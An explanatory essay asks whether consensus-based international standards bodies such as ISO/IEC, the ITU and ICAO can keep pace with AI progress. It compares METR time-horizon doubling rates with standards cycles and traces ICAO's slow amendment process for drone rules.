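# Can consensus-based international standard setting keep pace with AI?

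## What international standards are and who sets them

International standards are documents in which recognised organisations set common technical rules for use in many countries. They specify the dimensions of shipping containers, how telephone networks pass calls to each other, and the qualifications airline pilots need. Since the late 2010s, several of these organisations have also written standards for artificial intelligence (AI), on matters such as risk management and bias. The organisations work by consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and a standard usually takes two to five years to go from proposal to use. Developers of frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models of their day, release new ones weeks or months apart, which raises doubts about whether this process can work for AI.

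### What counts as a standard

A standard is usually defined, following ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by two of the largest standards bodies, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, is meant for common and repeated use, and aims to achieve the best degree of order possible in a given setting. Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, an Oxford study based on interviews with 50 AI standards experts.

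A standard is usually not binding on its own, unlike a treaty, which binds the states that join it, or a law, which binds everyone within a state's jurisdiction and is backed by courts and penalties. Company policies are also voluntary, and AI developers have published many, such as the safety frameworks that set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. But a company can write and change its policy alone, whereas a standard changes only when the body behind it agrees. Codes of conduct fall somewhere in between. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complains in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that people sometimes confuse these codes with standards, and gives the example of the code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments adopted in 2023.

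Definitions differ on whether a standard can be compulsory. Guide 2 allows for both voluntary and mandatory standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reserves the word for voluntary documents and calls mandatory ones "technical regulations". The wider sense is more useful here because it covers both aviation standards, which carry legal duties, and ISO standards, which do not.

### The bodies, their members and their votes

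The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for civil aviation. All 193 member states sit in its Assembly, and 36 of them sit on its Council. ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944 (United Nations, 1948), gives each state one vote in the Assembly. The Assembly elects the Council, which adopts the standards. ICAO now maintains more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), most of them in 19 Annexes to the Convention.

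States can opt out of ICAO's standards, but their airlines may still have to meet them to fly abroad. In Article 37, states promise to work together for "the highest practicable degree of uniformity". Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference at once, and the Council then tells all the other states. ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices* describes the result as a choice between applying a standard and declaring a departure from it. But if an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when its home state certified it, the certificate must list the shortfall, and the aircraft may then fly abroad only with the permission of the states it enters.

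The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has 194 member states and over 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations. A company that joins as a Sector Member may work in all the study groups, or expert committees, of its branch of the ITU, while an Associate pays less and picks one study group. Companies can write much of a text this way, but Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*, a guide for civil society groups, points out that only governments can vote. Each member state has one vote. The guide adds that membership fees keep many civil society groups away.

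The ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and more than 6,000 are in force. According to the ITU, they are not mandatory until a state adopts them in national law, but compliance is high. The ITU also oversees two treaties, the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations, which its Constitution makes binding on all member states. Under the International Telecommunication Regulations, a Recommendation mentioned in the treaty's text does not gain the treaty's legal status.

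The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are not part of the UN, and their members are not states. ISO admits one organisation per country, the one most representative of standardisation there. Many members are part of a government or have a mandate from one, such as China's, which is a state agency. Others are private, such as the American National Standards Institute, the non-profit that represents the United States. Digital Watch's *International Organization for Standardization* reports that ISO has 170 members and almost 25,000 standards, all of them voluntary. The IEC sets voluntary standards for electrical and electronic technology through national committees.

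ISO and the IEC write their AI standards together, in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi count 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Each country has one vote, but several people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that large technology companies with offices in many countries place experts on several national committees, and so help shape more than one country's position.

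Two other bodies often come up in comparisons with AI. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has more than 170 member states with one vote each. Its main safety rules are in treaties, which bind the states that join them. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), includes countries far outside Europe. The parties to its 1958 agreement vote on vehicle regulations, and each regulation binds the parties that choose to apply it.

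### How a voluntary document gains force

A voluntary standard becomes binding most directly through national law, when a legislature or regulator cites it in a rule. The European Union uses a softer version. When a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it does. Treaties can also cite standards. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, gives the example of the IMO's convention on safety at sea, which refers to ISO product standards.

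Governments can also require their suppliers to follow standards. Cihon found that individual project managers in the US Department of Defense decide whether to use an international standard for systems engineering. If they do, they cite it in the request for bids and write it into the contract, which binds the contractor to the standard without new legislation. They later judge the contractor's work against it.

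Certification works by improving a firm's reputation and winning it customers. An outside auditor checks that the firm meets a standard, and the firm shows the certificate to customers and regulators. Certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, could cost more than $100,000 per facility, yet Cihon reports over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017. Companies have begun to use a similar standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Certifying a model is harder than certifying an organisation. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees feared that a certificate for a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, might lose its value soon after an auditor issued it, because the developer keeps changing the model.

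Trade law also pushes governments to use international standards. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* leaves members free to decide whether to regulate a product. If a member does regulate, and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, Article 2.4 requires the member to base its rule on that standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Article 2.5 adds an incentive by presuming that a rule does not obstruct trade unnecessarily if it follows an international standard and serves an aim such as health, safety or national security. A country that objects has to rebut that presumption. A voluntary standard can therefore become the starting point for legislation in more than 160 countries.

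The WTO agreement treats a body as international only if its membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* adds the six principles for making such standards that a WTO committee agreed in 2000, including transparency, openness, and impartiality and consensus. Governments would therefore have no duty under the agreement to use a safety test written by a closed group of AI companies, even if the test were better and took only a month to write.

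The agreement has less force for AI than for products such as electrical plugs. It covers products and the ways of making them but not services, and Cihon notes that scholars disagree on whether it covers purely digital goods. It does not cover research inside a laboratory. Article 2.10 lets a government skip the usual advance notice to other members when urgent problems arise, though Cihon reads it more broadly, as permission to depart from international standards. Article 2.4 does allow such departures, and its exception is wide. Presumably a government could argue that a standard older than the models on its market is ineffective for its purpose. If so, a slow standard loses some of its influence on national law as well as its technical value.

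### Standards that firms want and standards that need a push

These levers matter more for some standards than for others. Some standards, which Cihon calls "network" standards, make products work together, such as the rules for Wi-Fi connections and the size of shipping containers. A phone that can call every other phone is worth more than one that can call only phones of the same brand, so manufacturers gain from a common standard, and once it exists none of them profits by leaving it. Firms may disagree over whose design to use, but they want a common standard and will adopt it without inspections.

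Other standards limit harm to people outside the transaction, and companies have an incentive not to follow these. Suppose two factories share a river. Each saves money by skipping the filter, whatever its neighbour does, so both skip it, even if both would prefer a clean river to the savings. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A written standard does not change these incentives, so something else has to reward compliance or penalise violation, such as a law, a big customer, an insurer, or a certificate that buyers look for. Cihon calls these "enforced" standards for that reason.

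Most AI safety standards belong in the same category as the filter. Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for technical standards to connect different companies' AI systems, except for open-source models, and a great deal of work on making AI safer or aligning different countries' rules. When developers have needed to connect systems, they have acted quickly and without prompting. One company, Anthropic, released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to link AI models to outside tools and data, in late 2024, and its rivals adopted it within months. Developers have no similar need for safety standards, because their models work without an ISO standard on bias. Several interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some leading developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal standards bodies.

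Cihon expected the difficulty to be greatest for safety rules on basic research, because no customer asks for them. Even a safety standard published on time could go unused until a government or a powerful buyer backed it.

### What keeping pace would mean

People who ask whether standards can keep pace with AI may have any of three things in mind.

Keeping pace may mean that a standard exists before the systems it covers are in use. By that measure, standard setting was late for the current generation of AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in 2023.

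Keeping pace may mean that a standard's content still fits AI systems when the standard applies. In 2024, ISO and the IEC published a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, but it deals with an earlier generation of systems. These sort cases into classes or predict a number, as a tool that ranks job applicants does. Roberts and Ziosi doubt how far the specification applies to language models, which produce free text and can slight a group of people in ways that counting accepted and rejected applicants would not reveal.

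Or they may mean that the body can revise a standard before it misleads anyone. An outdated standard can be worse than none, since a firm that passes an obsolete test holds a certificate that gives buyers and regulators unwarranted reassurance. The ICC considers it a strength that standards bodies regularly decide whether to revise, confirm or withdraw their published standards. Whether these reviews are a strength for AI depends on how much the models change between them.

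How promptly a standard is published does not determine how long it stays useful. A standard for how a company manages risk may be published late but go out of date slowly, while a test for a particular dangerous capability may be published on time and be useless a year later.

Cihon (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, recommended standards as an agile tool because a standard normally takes no more than four years to publish, whereas the OECD's privacy principles had needed nearly 40 years to gain real force. Standards are still fast compared with treaties and legislation, but they are slow compared with AI models, which go through several generations in four years.

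The worry that standard setting cannot keep pace with AI draws on two older ideas. The first is "the pacing problem", the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a 2011 book edited by the American law professor Gary Marchant and colleagues. The phrase means that technology speeds up while the institutions that oversee it do not. The second is a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to decide what to change. By the time the harms are clear, industry and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A faster procedure would ease the pacing problem. It would do much less for Collingridge's dilemma and may even worsen it,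 because a committee that finishes two years sooner has two years' less evidence on which to base its rules.

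## How far AI moves during one standards cycle

How outdated a standard is when it takes effect depends on how long it took to develop and how quickly AI changed in the meantime. The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* summarises a discussion in which Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, objected that ISO and the IEC had taken four to five years to produce their standard on AI risk management. The pace of AI is harder to measure than the time a standard takes, and the best-known attempt to measure it comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do.

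### METR's time horizon

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the times of those who finish. An AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the chance of success *p* from the human time *t*:

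p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

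In March 2025, METR's first paper on the measure found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, at about 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a little over four months.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That fits the older figure of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Forty hours is about 17 times as long, or just over four doublings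 in fifteen months, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

The research group Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI progress has accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, including METR's. It links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models.

### What the arithmetic gives

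If a measure doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a standards cycle of *T* months. The table gives this factor for METR's first published doubling time, a round four months and the latest figure.

| Length of cycle | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times | 102 times |
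| 36 months | 35 times | 512 times | 1,024 times |

Suppose a committee starts work when the best models can handle a one-week task, and the length of task they can handle doubles every four months. After two months, the models can handle a task of about a week and a half, and the committee's first draft probably still describes them well. After two years, they can handle a 64-week task.

Growth over one cycle depends only on the ratio of *T* to *d*, so faster technology can cancel out a faster procedure. When the doubling time was seven months, the horizon grew 35-fold in the three years a standards body needed to finish. If that body has since cut its procedure to two years, but the doubling time has fallen to four months, the horizon now grows 64-fold per cycle, and the body is further behind than before. To keep growth within a single doubling, it would have to finish in four months.

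Insurers have the same difficulty, because they price risk from records of past losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that when the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, these records always lag behind the systems being insured. It proposes that insurers base prices partly on current performance tests.

The formula is a poor forecast over long periods, so it is more useful for comparing procedures than for predicting what models will do in 2031. At four months per doubling, task length would grow by a factor of nearly 33,000 in five years, turning a one-week task into more than 600 years of work. It is hard to say what such a task would be or how anyone could time a person doing it.

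### What the measure leaves out

A model with twice the time horizon is not twice as capable in any general sense. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the growth that METR recorded in that range therefore presumably took little improvement in capability. Outside that range the relation is close to linear, so this matters less for today's models, whose horizons are far longer.

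A 50% success rate is also far below what most safety standards would accept. METR publishes 80% horizons too, and these have grown at a very similar rate. It does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

METR's original tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when the grading is holistic. The November update added work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. This matters for standards bodies because designing sound tests is a large part of writing a standard for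 AI, and the part where they could most use help.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which is closer to ordinary paid work, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, but the best success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Most standards bodies need longer than that to get from a proposal to a published text. The doubling formula does not apply here because a percentage cannot keep growing at that rate.

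Neither measure shows which standards are out of date. The ISO and IEC specification on bias would fit language models badly even if the models' time horizon had not grown. A test built on a ten-hour hacking task may be obsolete after the time horizon doubles once, while a rule on who signs off each release may still work after many doublings.

Keeping measurements current is hard even for METR, a specialist group with no member states to consult or ballots to hold. In May 2026 it warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Each evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and at that point it had no results for the recent models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

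### Releases and the work behind them

In early 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and unveiled Claude Mythos Preview about two months later. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2, which METR measured in February, to GPT-5.5 by early May. Releases came closer together in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about six weeks after Claude Opus 5.5. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). At one model every six weeks, a single company would release about 17 during a standards committee's two-year cycle.

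Release counts can overstate progress, since a company may split one advance into several small releases or offer the same model in two versions. They matter to a committee mainly because it may have to check after each release whether its draft still applies.

They also show only the models that companies choose to release. To look beyond released models, METR placed staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

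*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on an index Anthropic adapted from Epoch AI's have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

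When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. That lower figure may be the better guide for a standards body, whose rules have to fit the whole industry, not just one of its fastest companies.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. A standards committee would have even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation. A committee that knows only the released models may therefore misjudge the pace of progress as well as the current level of capability.

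The acceleration also casts doubt on a fixed doubling time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times, but stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

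If better models speed up researchers further, *d* will shrink while a committee is still drafting. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months in the first year of a two-year cycle and every two months in the second. It would then grow 512-fold over the cycle. If it kept doubling every four months, it would grow only 64-fold, and a 512-fold increase would take three years. The faster growth depends on Cotra's default assumption that the gains compound, and one year of data from one company is not enough to establish whether they do.

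### When a product needs approval first

Licensed industries need a different test of lateness from the one used so far, which counts a standard as late if AI capability has moved on without it. An airline cannot fly an aircraft with a new kind of control software until an aviation authority has certified it, however good the software is, so a late standard delays the software's use.

Two industry standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have had a joint committee on AI in aircraft and ground systems since 2019. Two of its leaders come from Airbus and Thales. The committee first worked out why existing standards were inadequate, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. Engineers normally assure flight software by tracing each part of the code to a written requirement. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so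 there may be no line of code to trace.

The main standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, is meant to cover how manufacturers develop systems that use machine learning and show that those systems are safe. The committee released a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Its slides for a meeting with the US aviation regulator that month, EUROCAE and SAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's page, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in June 2027, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

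The work has therefore taken about seven years. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, that is about 13 doublings, or growth of roughly 8,000 times. Yet this growth in capability did not put uncertified machine learning in control of airliners during that time. Although the delay also holds back systems that would have prevented accidents, it spares passengers the risk of a technology that the rules do not yet cover.

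In most countries, general-purpose models reach the public without such a gate. A developer can release a chatbot without asking a regulator first, and anyone with a browser can use it the same day. This also weakens the gates that do exist, because they cover specific products, and people can put the same questions to a chatbot instead. A hospital may need approval to install a diagnostic system, but a doctor can describe the patient to a chatbot on a phone.

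### Who sets the pace of the effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would extend the lesson of aviation to much of the economy. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than the pace of progress in the models will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

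If they are right, a standards body should compare its cycle with the time that hospitals, banks and ministries need to adopt a system, rather than with the time between models. A three-year procedure looks adequate when a hospital takes five years to choose, buy and install a diagnostic system, even though it looks hopeless against a four-month doubling time. The committee can also learn from the first hospitals to try such a system.

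The three say that institutions need serious reform, and they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. They would start the analysis with the clinical-trial bottleneck and then ask how to test drugs faster.

The argument holds best where an organisation has to adopt AI before AI can do much good or harm. It is weaker for computer crime, because a criminal can use AI without a procurement process and attack victims who have not adopted it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help.

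In this case slow institutions make matters worse. An attacker can use a new capability within hours of getting it, while a hospital that has to fix the flaw may need weeks to test the update and find a quiet night to install it. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where they say it has not kept up. It is easy to check whether a break-in to a computer has succeeded, so their distinction suggests that cyber capability will keep growing at the faster rate.

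They expect highly capable models to remain widely available regardless of the rules, and want society to invest in resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. For a standards body, that would mean spending less effort on the newest model and more on the software and networks it might attack. A rule that hospitals must keep offline backups, for example, does not go out of date when a laboratory releases a better model.

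That kind of resilience does less to address what happens inside the laboratories. The models speeding up Anthropic's research run on the company's own computers, in some cases before the public has heard of them. Anthropic can use them without waiting for customers to adopt them or a regulator to license them. A standard that applies when a product goes on sale comes too late for this use, even if the committee finished it years earlier.

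## How ICAO amends its standards

In aviation, a late standard delays the use of a technology, so ICAO's procedure affects when airlines and air traffic controllers can use AI in work that needs approval. ICAO says it typically takes about two years to get from a first proposal to formal adoption, depending on the proposal's nature and priority. That figure excludes the time states need to agree that a problem calls for an international rule, and the months or years between adoption and the day the rule applies.

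### From a proposal to a vote

Article 37 of the Chicago Convention requires ICAO to adopt and amend standards on a list of subjects, from airworthiness to the licensing of crew, and on other matters that affect the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. That last clause is broad enough to cover AI, so ICAO could write AI standards without amending the treaty.

The Air Navigation Commission, made up of 19 technical experts, manages most of the work. A state, an international organisation or one of ICAO's own expert panels can make a proposal. Before a panel starts drafting, the Commission normally has to approve a "job card" that describes the task, and it can be strict about this. In autumn 2023 it turned down a card for guidance on high-altitude platforms, craft that stay in the upper atmosphere for long periods. It did not dispute the need for the work but found the scope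 unclear. According to the *Report on the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2024) by IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, the Commission refused IFATCA's request for approval in principle, which would have let the panel begin.

States and international organisations nominate the panel's members. ICAO does not pay them, and they usually have other jobs. A panel may meet only once or twice a year. Drafting varies in length more than any other stage, from months for a small correction to a decade for a new kind of aircraft.

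The Commission first sees the draft at the preliminary review, where it considers whether the text is mature enough to send to states. IFATCA's *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026) describes a draft that was not ready. In 2025 the Commission received new procedures for flights that lose radio contact. When members questioned some of the details, ICAO's staff discovered that the drafters had not properly consulted the panel on flight operations, and the proposal went no further.

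A draft that passes goes to all member states and to interested organisations in a "State letter". Under ICAO Assembly policy, states should have at least three months to comment, although the Council can skip the consultation if it considers a matter urgent. The United States' 2022 paper *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation* reproduces this policy and proposes changes to it. The Commission studies the replies in a final review and then sends a report to the Council. Replies can change a proposal substantially. After states commented on a recent proposal for aircraft transponders, the compliance date for newly certified models moved from January 2027 to January 2030.

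Article 54(l) makes adopting standards a mandatory function of the Council, and Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote, which is 24 of the Council's 36 members. ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026) reports that Ecuador's ratification in June completed the legal requirements for the Council to grow to 40 members, which will soon raise the threshold to 27 votes.

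The ICAO Council meets three times a year but, according to the Council of the European Union, normally adopts standards only in its winter session, between January and March. It can make exceptions, and an amendment on safety management came before it in June 2025. Under Assembly policy, no Annex should change more than once in a calendar year. A draft that misses the winter session by a few weeks may therefore wait another year.

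The Commission is also short of meeting time. In 2023 it cut its sessions from nine weeks to seven to save money, found that it could not finish its work, and added a week back. IFATCA also reports on an internal ICAO assessment that covered 158 member states. The states were very satisfied with the standards overall but wanted ICAO to improve the pace of revision and the dates it sets for compliance. The assessment attributed much of the strain to a growing workload and a budget that had not increased in 16 years. More staff and longer sessions would presumably shorten some of the queues without limiting anyone's right to be consulted.

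### From a vote to a rule that applies

After the vote, a majority of member states can still veto an amendment under Article 90 by registering their disapproval within three months, or within a longer period that the Council sets. Otherwise, the amendment takes effect. With 193 members, 97 would have to object, so a state that does not reply in effect supports the amendment. Under Assembly policy, states should get a full three months to respond, and in practice the Council allows about four. When the Council adopted an amendment on aeronautical information on 2 April 2025, for example, ICAO (2025) told states that it would take effect on 4 August, except for any part that a majority had rejected by then.

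States have little reason to use this veto, because they have already had a chance to comment. In March, before the ICAO Council had voted on an amendment about accident investigation, the European Union (2026) decided not to register disapproval as long as the ICAO Council made no substantial change. The Council of the European Union's *EU coordination for the 237th session of the ICAO Council* (2026) proposed the same position on more than a dozen other amendments.

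An amendment becomes part of the Annex when it takes effect, but states do not have to apply it until its applicability date, which is often in November. The interval gives legislatures time to change national law, manufacturers time to build equipment and airlines time to install it. It may be less than four months, as it was for the 2025 amendment on aeronautical information, or more than five years. ICAO's *Annex Amendments That Have Become Effective in 2025* (2025) gives applicability dates from November 2025 to November 2030. A state that still departs from the standard on the applicability date has to file a difference under Article 38.

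Some of this slowness is deliberate. Assembly policy is to keep the standards highly stable so that states can keep their own regulations stable. The Assembly also notes that many members have difficulty "keeping pace with frequent amendments to Annexes", so ICAO may already be amending its standards too fast for aviation authorities with small staffs.

### A change of definitions

Amendment 63 to Annex 4, which covers aeronautical charts, shows how long a routine change can take. It updates the definitions of area navigation and performance-based navigation, along with the matching terms in the rules for five kinds of chart. Area navigation lets an aircraft fly any chosen path instead of going from beacon to beacon, and performance-based navigation sets how accurately the aircraft must follow that path. The amendment requires no new equipment, and no state seems likely to oppose it.

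CAAF's *Adoption of Amendment 63 to Annex 4* (2026), a notice from Fiji's civil aviation authority, traces the amendment to the eighth meeting of ICAO's Flight Operations Panel. The panel held its ninth meeting in April 2023, so the proposal dates from before then. ICAO consulted states in 2023. ICAO's *Order of Business for the Third and Fourth Meetings* (2026) lists the amendment on the Council's agenda for 25 and 27 March 2026. CAAF dates the amendment 10 April 2026, probably the date of the letter that announced it, and gives 3 August as the effective date and 26 November as the applicability date.

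A change of definitions took more than three and a half years from the panel's meeting to the applicability date. The formal steps after the vote took only eight months. The longest gap, more than two years, was between the consultation and the vote. The new definitions follow from a larger revision of Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft. ICAO consulted states on much of that revision in the same letter, and the Council received it at the same session. The definitions probably had to wait for the larger revision, because having two Annexes define the same term differently would be worse than leaving both slightly out of date.

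### Remotely piloted aircraft

ICAO's standards for remotely piloted aircraft are the closest recent parallel to AI, because ICAO also had to fit a new technology into rules that assume a human pilot on board. They cover large drones that cross borders and share airspace with airliners. Meanwhile, states have applied national rules to drones in their own airspace.

ICAO recognised the need for international standards for remotely piloted aircraft in 2006 and created a dedicated panel in May 2014. Drafting had begun in 2011, according to Diotalevi (2026) in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*. The standards then came in packages. Freight News (2021) reported in March 2021 that the Council had adopted the airworthiness standards, which set out how authorities certify the aircraft and the pilot's station on the ground. According to an ITU document,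 a first set of standards for the control link, the radio or satellite connection between pilot and aircraft, dates from the same year. The Council adopted the operating standards on 18 March 2024, according to standart.aero's *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations*.

| Package | Adopted | Effective | Applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | By March 2021 | 12 July 2021 | 26 November 2026 |
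| Control link, first part | 2021 | July 2021 | November 2026 |
| Operations | 18 March 2024 | 22 July 2024 | Originally 26 November 2026, now November 2030 |
| Air traffic management, collision avoidance, rest of control link | Panel approved the drafts in March 2026 | | Expected November 2030 |

All the standards were meant to apply from November 2026. In late 2024 the Commission worried that the remaining packages would not be ready, and considered moving the operating standards to 2028. A year later it chose November 2030, a date from which it was highly confident that everything would apply together. ICAO's *Order of Business for the Fourth Meeting* (2026) listed the necessary amendment as Council business for 27 March 2026. By 14 May, Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026) listed the operating standards as amended, which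 indicates that the Council agreed. If the new date holds, the operating standards will apply 24 years after ICAO recognised the need for them.

Technical novelty explains part of that time. The control link adds a delay between a controller's instruction and the aircraft's response. The panel had assumed that controllers could handle remotely piloted aircraft like any others. Diotalevi, who represents the controllers' federation on the panel, warns that the delay may force controllers to keep these aircraft further apart, especially around airports. The federation has raised this possibility since 2018, and the panel has still not published its final results.

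Interception raises a different problem, because military jets rely heavily on visual signals to the aircraft they intercept, and a drone has no pilot on board to see them. The drone's collision-avoidance system might also steer it away from the jet, which could look like an attempt to escape. The panel agreed to set up a task force on this in 2020. Its solutions include a standard radio phrase for a lost control link and a warning to military pilots that the drone may manoeuvre by itself. These rules could not have been copied from conventional aviation, and writing them took experts in several fields.

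Coordination also took time. About 15 panels and other expert groups worked on the operating standards, and Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV* reports eight rounds of consultation among them. Each group covers its own subject, such as airworthiness, communications, accident investigation or dangerous goods, and drones involve nearly all of these subjects. Diotalevi writes that the controllers' federation submitted three papers before the panel's chair acknowledged problems with how the packages fitted together. The panel then checked the drafts against each other and ran a tabletop exercise to find gaps. At the request of ICAO's staff, the exercise tested whether states could apply the rules, not whether the rules were safe.

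The lead time for states and industry is the easiest part to measure. The airworthiness standards had more than five and a half years between adoption and their applicability date, and the operating standards originally had two years and eight months. Manufacturers need such periods to design and certify aircraft, and authorities need them to train inspectors. Coordination caused most of the extra four-year delay to the operating standards, which were ready but had to wait for the packages they depended on.

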